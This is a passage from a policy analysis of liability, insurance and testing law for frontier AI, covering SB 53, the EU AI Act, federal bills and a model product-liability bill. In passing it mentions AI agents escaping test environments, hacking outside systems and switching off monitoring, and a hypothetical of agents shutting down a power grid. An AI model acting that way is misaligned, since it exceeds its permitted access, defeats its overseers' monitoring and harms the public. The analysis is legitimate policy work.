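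Insurers can also estimate losses from hypothetical disasters. A federal terrorism insurance programme asks them what they would lose in scenarios such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta or an attack that disables several cloud-computing platforms. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes a similar exercise for AI. It would show how much damage insurers might have to pay for and which of their policies a single event could trigger at once. It would be much less useful for estimating how likely the event is, which insurers also need to know to set a premium.

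Records of real AI incidents would help insurers estimate how often they happen. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's system for reporting safety problems. If the database showed that AI agents had left their test environments 200 times and reached an outside system in 20 of those cases, an insurer could estimate how often an escape reaches an outside system. It would still have to judge how many such escapes to expect for each one that causes a disaster.

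Insurers need access to AI models as well as data. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, the insurance broker Gallagher asked what it would mean for reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, if developers kept their most capable models from the people who evaluate them. Developers can currently go without insurance. A legal requirement to buy it would give an insurer some leverage, since the insurer could refuse to cover a developer that would not give a qualified evaluator access.

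### What insurers sell now

Many insurers are trying to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. In late 2025, AIG and others asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's* quotes a cyber insurance manager at the insurer Mosaic, who told the Financial Times that AI was "too much of a black box". By September 2026, CSIS was urging regulators to act before template exclusions became standard in the next generation of policies. An exclusion makes a business's existing policy less likely to pay if the business is harmed by an AI agent or sued over one.

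Tran reports, however, that some major insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. Such losses are comparatively easy to insure because the victim is identifiable, the loss is measurable, and one mistake seldom causes many others. Insurers may learn something from these policies about how models fail, but the policies give a developer little reason to test whether its model could help someone grow a virus.

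AI developers have struggled to buy enough insurance even for ordinary lawsuits. Semafor reported in October 2025 that traditional insurers could not provide sufficient capacity for companies of this size. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion the company had agreed to pay authors in a copyright case. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a fixed limit. Semafor compares the position to cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers without a history of claims lost heavily, then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and built better models. Those insurers could learn from thousands of ordinary attacks and survive misjudging any one of them, but a first AI catastrophe might be too large to learn from in this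 way.

Anthropic filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In it, the company warned prospective shareholders that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning appears again on page 53 of the amended version of 10 November, which Platkin LLP cites in the nonprofits' complaint.

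Companies list every serious danger in such documents, partly to protect themselves against claims by shareholders who lose money later, so the warning does not show how likely a catastrophe is. It is still useful evidence, because Anthropic could hardly argue in court that it had never considered a loss beyond its means. The warning also distinguishes a shortage of insurance capacity from a shortage of expertise, and the two need different remedies. A pool of insurers, with a government promise to cover losses above the pool's limit, can provide more capacity but not more expertise.

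CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for AI losses that the private market cannot absorb, but to introduce it in stages. Going slowly makes sense, because promising public money before anyone can price the risk may encourage the releases it is meant to insure. The victims may also be abroad. Under an international nuclear convention, other countries would add only about $57 million to the cover for an American reactor accident, and AI has no such convention. The government would also lack the control it has over reactors, because developers can release frontier models without a licence, while commercial reactors in the United States need one that the NRC can withdraw.

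## Bills and laws on liability and testing for advanced AI

California and New York have passed laws about what frontier developers must disclose and report, and the European Union requires them to test their most capable models. Several American bills would change who pays when a frontier model causes harm, but none has become law.

These bills and laws differ on who is liable, what standard of liability applies, whether a developer can plead ignorance of a danger, and what testing or outside assessment it must arrange.

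### Laws that legislatures have passed

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and, when they release a new model, disclose how much outside evaluators contributed to its assessment. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives victims no new right to sue for compensation.

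SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the tests. A developer that honestly describes a weak test and then runs it has complied, and it does not have to hire an outside assessor. In practice, developers can therefore mostly avoid penalties for risks they did not know about. The penalty is also small compared with what a developer can save by not testing. In the earlier example, that saving averaged $24 million, so a $1 million penalty would not persuade the developer to test even if the state were certain to catch it. The law may have more effect through ordinary lawsuits, because a published framework shows which precautions a company thought feasible.

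New York's RAISE Act imposes much the same duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court would have had to judge the release itself. Later amendments removed this prohibition.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a statutory duty to investigate. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission can fine a developer that fails to do this up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so before anyone is harmed, whereas a negligence claim requires harm.

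Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the AI Act agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The act covers only actual or reasonably foreseeable effects, so a developer can still argue that nobody could have predicted a danger. It also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover agents that escape from an internal test of an unreleased model. The act provides no compensation for victims, but if a developer breaks its safety rules, that could help them prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

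### Two proposals that failed

Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Under the bill, the developer of a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, assess the model before release, and hire an independent auditor every year. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, so ignorance due to a failure to investigate would have counted against the developer.

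If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the limit in SB 53. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not on whether people used them in risky settings, and that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

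The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but a court could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The Product Liability Directive gives individuals similar help, but the withdrawn directive would also have helped businesses, such as a power company that lost money in a blackout.

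### Proposals in Congress

Congress has enacted none of the federal proposals. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and a defective or unreasonably dangerous product. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which criticises the bill, quotes its standard as "failure to exercise reasonable care". Under that standard, a developer would be liable only for dangers it should have found, which excludes any that nobody could have found. The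 claim over an unreasonably dangerous product might go further, because courts have traditionally used similar words for strict liability.

If the developer is insolvent or outside the reach of American courts, the bill also lets the victim recover from the business that deployed the system, which may then seek the money from the developer. A hospital that deploys AI, for example, would have a reason to avoid developers that could not cover the cost of an accident. This provision would not help if the developer had been using the model itself, or if the user was a terrorist.

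Hawley's second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, responds to the agents that broke into other systems. He and Senator Chris Murphy introduced it around the start of October 2026, and it would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Existing hacking laws don't fit AI agents well. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said at a Senate hearing that some of them require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

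*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US senator's bill that would make a developer liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. OpenAI was testing for hacking ability in July, so a dispute over its liability as a developer under this bill would mainly be about whether its containment and monitoring were reasonable.

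Murphy wants responsible executives to risk prison. But imprisoning someone for what they should have known is much harsher than making their company pay for the damage, and prosecutors would do better to reserve prison for those who ignored a danger they knew about.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Most victims of a catastrophe would be third parties. Trahan released the draft on 7 October, the same day that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic risks (*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, Law360).

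Trahan had already worked with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, on a bill about testing. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed outside assessors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes audits twice a year, with extra ones on request. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that the draft would have shielded the assessors from liability.

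In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Larger developers have more duties under the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A "large" developer is one that, within three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it followed that framework. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also keep an outside assessor who judges whether its precautions are good enough. The assessor can see unredacted records at any time and must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The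 Secretary could then suspend work on the model, including its use inside the company.

The penalty for breaking the audit and assessment rules is up to $1 million per violation per day, so within 24 days the penalty for one violation could match the $24 million saved by not testing. The text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also requires the government to revoke an assessor's licence if a model that the assessor verified turns out to lack acceptable protection, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. An assessor could therefore lose its business over a danger that it missed, even if it had been careful. This gives assessors a strong incentive to be thorough, but it may discourage good ones from applying for a licence. It also doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient assessor on the list.

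Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, says developers would owe a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain unsafe models. No text had appeared by mid-September. Reuters described the proposal as a requirement to mitigate known major risks. If the final bill covered only known risks, it would reward developers for not testing. An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, used a better standard, a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

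Anthropic's own legislative proposal, from June 2026, would mostly stop developers from vetoing an unwelcome outside review.

The table compares these texts with a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published in July 2026 for states to adopt.

| Text | Who is liable | Standard | Is not knowing an excuse? | Testing and outside assessment |
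|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Publish a framework and follow it | Mostly yes | Developer chooses its tests and discloses any outside role |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 | Mostly yes | Much the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers of models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce those risks | Only if the risk was not reasonably foreseeable | Evaluation compulsory; outside evaluators under a voluntary code |
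| SB 1047 (failed 2024) | Developers of the costliest models | Reasonable care | Not if the developer failed to investigate properly | Assessment before release; yearly outside audit |
| EU AI Liability Directive (failed 2025) | Whoever was at fault | Fault, with some presumptions | Yes, if the ignorance was not careless | None |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Developers, sometimes deployers | Mainly reasonable care | Only if care would not have revealed the danger | None |
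| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Follow a framework; for the largest, benefits must outweigh risks | Only if the risk was not foreseeable | Yearly audit; ongoing outside assessment for the largest |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | Developers and operators | Reasonable safeguards for developers; knowledge for operators | Not for developers that should have known | None |
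| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers of the most capable models | Design to prevent catastrophe | Unsettled | Under negotiation |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | Product defect | Unexpected behaviour is no defence | Courts consider the quality and independence of testing |

### The model bill, clause by clause

Section 4 of the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify a frontier model as a product, even if the developer delivers it as an online service. Section 3 defines a frontier model broadly, as any model that can handle at least two kinds of mental task and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if it ran without meaningful human control. Many fairly ordinary chatbots might qualify, so a legislature that wanted to spare small firms would need to narrow the definition.

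Section 4 also bars the defence that a model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. A harmful output counts as the model's product whether or not anyone foresaw it. A victim must still prove under section 7 that the model was defective, so a developer is not automatically liable for unknowable dangers. For example, if a developer's agents shut down a power grid, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody expected this, but it could argue that its model met every standard that a court could reasonably apply.

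Section 5 treats the developer as the manufacturer unless the developer proves that somebody else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine retraining doesn't count as a substantial alteration, and neither does a change that the developer should have known would become possible once it released the model. People have stripped the safeguards from many models with published weights, so a company that publishes weights should know this can happen and could seldom blame the person who did it.

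Section 6 lets victims recover the whole loss from any developer, distributor or deployer that helped cause it, leaving those companies to divide the cost among themselves. Each company's share depends partly on how much access it had to information about the model's behaviour and risks. A developer that kept its test results from customers would tend to pay a larger share. It also couldn't use a contract to make its customers reimburse it. This restriction protects small customers, but it would also prevent a useful bargain in which a software company accepts responsibility for accidents it causes by ignoring the developer's instructions.

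Section 7 contains most of the law on what a developer should have done. Courts must consider the state of the art at the time, but following it does not by itself protect a developer whose model fell short of the practices listed in the section. These include giving people a genuine ability to understand, direct and countermand the model in time to prevent harm. In the power grid case, nobody could have predicted how the agents would interact, but a court could ask whether anyone was able to stop them once the outages began, because the developer could have tested its shutdown system without predicting that interaction.

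A court that read the word "understand" in the clause literally might find every frontier model defective, because nobody fully understands how these models work. A more sensible test would be whether operators understood enough of what the model was doing to intervene.

The court must also consider whether testing before release was reasonable "in scope, rigor, and independence". Testers should have enough expertise, time and access to find foreseeable failures. This standard suits the case of the foreign weapons programme that only cleared scientists could have recognised. A developer that relied on its own biologists would have to explain why they were expert and independent enough. But the bill does not specify how a developer should get help from government scientists who refuse to give it, and the failure must still have been foreseeable.

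Under the bill, developers must keep records of tests, incidents and model behaviour for at least six years after release. If they cannot produce the records, the court may assume that the missing records would have hurt their case. A developer that never ran a biological test would have no results to produce, so it could not benefit from its failure to test the way Wagner's chemical manufacturers did. The same would apply if its agents had switched off the monitoring. The bill makes no exception for records lost innocently, but the assumption is optional, so a judge could decline to make it after an ordinary server failure.

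This inference applies only to whether the model was defective, and victims would still have to prove that the model caused their losses. In the earlier example, victims had a one in five chance of proving causation. The developer chose not to test because it expected to pay $16 million if it did not test, less than the $24 million it would spend if it did. If a legislature extended the inference to causation and this raised the victims' chance to two in five, the developer would expect to pay $32 million without testing, so it would test.

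The remaining sections apply the law broadly, covering harm to a state's residents, models that people can use from within the state, and developers that regularly do business there. The law also applies to models released before it took effect, provided the harm came afterwards. This would give developers a reason to re-examine old models, though they could do little about a problem in a model whose weights are already public.

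### Whether to rely on lawsuits or rules

The Trump administration has mostly preferred existing liability law to new regulation. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. This position appeals to people who distrust regulators, because courts can act without anyone having to predict the technology.

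However, courts have not yet settled basic questions such as whether a model is a product, and they may be slow to do so. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that tort cases often take years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, and most end in settlements, which create no precedent. A developer could release several generations of models before a court ruled on the first. Ohm, who praised the flexibility of the common law at the Senate hearing, still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

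The administration has also obtained a commitment to safety values from AI executives, who signed it at the White House in September. Roll Call reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It lists controls and audits that companies should implement. No regulator can enforce it as law, but a victim could cite it as evidence of what the industry thought reasonable.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) agrees that liability should come first but would change it a great deal. Weil argues that a government can tax carbon emissions because it can measure each ton and estimate the damage, but it has no such measure of the risk that an AI developer's decisions create. It is easier to trace an AI accident to a company, so Weil would make the company pay afterwards, through strict liability and punitive damages for near misses.

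Weil also argues that strict liability does more than regulation to encourage new safety methods, because a regulator can require only practices that people already know about.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would give tort law a smaller role. They see it as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. Damages may fail to deter because developers cannot pay them and because judges sometimes restrict liability when the sum would be enormous. Regulation also works better on developers that underestimate the danger, because a rule requiring every developer to run certain tests applies whatever each company believes.

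The three also see weaknesses in regulation that tort law can offset. A company may find it easier to influence one agency than courts in fifty states, and it may hide a violation that a later lawsuit would expose. But they have similar doubts about courts, because judges and juries rely on expert witnesses, and many leading experts on frontier AI have close professional and social ties to the companies that build it.

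Weil replies to several of these points, arguing that a legislature could enact strict liability in advance, so that developers need not wait for the courts. It could also require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, so that an optimistic developer would need coverage from a more cautious insurer before a release. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because of the benefits to outsiders, but in Weil's view those benefits would justify a grant or a prize for useful work, not permission to impose risks on strangers. Juries would struggle to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but regulators also have to estimate it when they decide how strict to be, and they must do so without a jury's knowledge of how the model failed.

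That last advantage depends on the model failing in a small way first. If an epidemic or a takeover happened with no earlier accident, the jury would get its information too late, and a regulator's rough guess would be much more useful. Weil accepts that liability works poorly without warning shots, and would also consider direct regulation of open-weight releases and government help against hackers working for foreign states.

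The two positions are closer in practice than the articles' titles suggest. A developer that cannot release a model without insurance needs an insurer's permission, which is much like needing a licence. The more important disagreement is about harms that regulators have not thought of. Regulation offers no protection against these until somebody writes a rule, while strict liability gives the developer a reason to look for them from the start. Regulation works better for known dangers that could cost more than any company or insurer can pay, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

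### Complying with the rules as a defence

Under ordinary tort law, a developer that has passed every required audit can offer its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find it careless. California's SB 813 takes the same approach to audits, and the model bill applies it to compliance with government rules and industry standards.

There are fair arguments for giving compliance more weight. Regulators can consider a model's benefits as well as its risks, while a jury sees mainly the people the model injured. Juries in fifty states might also reach inconsistent verdicts about the same test. But making compliance a complete defence would give a developer no reason to do more than the rules require. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that safety practices would then stop improving while knowledge of AI safety is still very immature. They also think it would be a mistake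 to give frontier AI a liability shield as broad and unconditional as the one Congress gave online platforms in 1996 for what their users post.

A developer could comply with the FRONTIER Act and still be careless, because the act defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model in the first chapter's example, with $600 million of benefits and $500 million of expected harm, would meet that definition even if its developer left out a $50 million safeguard that would cut the expected harm to $100 million. Leaving it out would clearly be negligent under the Hand formula, because the safeguard would prevent $400 million of expected harm for $50 million.

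Compliance should therefore not excuse a developer from compensating victims. It is a better reason to spare the developer punitive damages, as long as the developer told the regulator what it knew. A stronger defence makes sense only when the government examined the particular danger with full information and ordered the developer to do what the victim complains about. For example, if an agency ordered a company to keep a monitoring system running and the system caused an accident, it would be unfair to call the company negligent, because it had no lawful choice.

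Under strict liability, following the rules would not affect compensation. A legislature could still use the rules to counter developers' fear that their safety records will help claimants. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, and treating that work as evidence that they were not negligent. The law should then give credit for acting on the documented risks, because otherwise a developer could earn protection by recording a danger and ignoring it.

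### What federal pre-emption would remove

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. The June draft would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years. The sponsors said in *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) that common-law remedies, including product liability claims, would survive, as would laws about how people use AI after its release.

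The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aim the clause at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires third-party audits. Developers would owe similar duties under federal law, and state attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce those duties. States would mainly lose the power to add stricter requirements when they noticed a new danger. This is a considerable loss, because California and New York acted while Congress was still debating.

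*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group ARI, criticises the clause and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. If Congress underfunded the new federal office or later repealed the duties, states might have neither their own rules nor effective federal ones.

Negligence, nuisance and ordinary product liability claims should survive, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws. A state law written only for frontier developers is less likely to survive. If a state adopted the model bill, a developer could argue that its provisions on independent testing and record-keeping impose obligations about audits and transparency. The state would reply that these provisions only help a court decide whether a product was defective. This dispute could delay victims' cases for years.

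Even a clause that preserves tort law may not protect every claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver hurt in a 1987 car argued that it should have had an airbag. Federal rules had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. Under the statute behind those rules, complying with them did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The US Supreme Court still rejected the claim, five to four, because it conflicted with the government's plan to phase in a mix of restraints. If federal regulations let AI developers choose between two ways of monitoring agents, a developer sued for choosing the weaker one could likewise argue that the claim conflicts with federal policy.

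The Supreme Court has also treated a damages award as a kind of state regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it rejected claims by a man injured when a balloon catheter burst in his artery, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a detailed review and a federal statute prohibited states from adding different requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it ruled that a musician who lost part of her arm after a drug injection could sue over the drug's warning, which the same agency had approved. The drug law contained no comparable prohibition, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning on its own initiative.

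These cases show that much would depend on the exact wording of the Senate bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar are negotiating, which would also override state AI laws. If it barred state "requirements" about frontier safety without expressly protecting claims for damages, a court might decide that victims could not sue over a danger the federal government had reviewed. The AI LEAD Act is much safer for victims because it would displace state law only where the two conflict and would let states provide stronger protection. Most existing liability law is state law, so anyone who prefers it to regulation has a particular reason to insist on similar wording.
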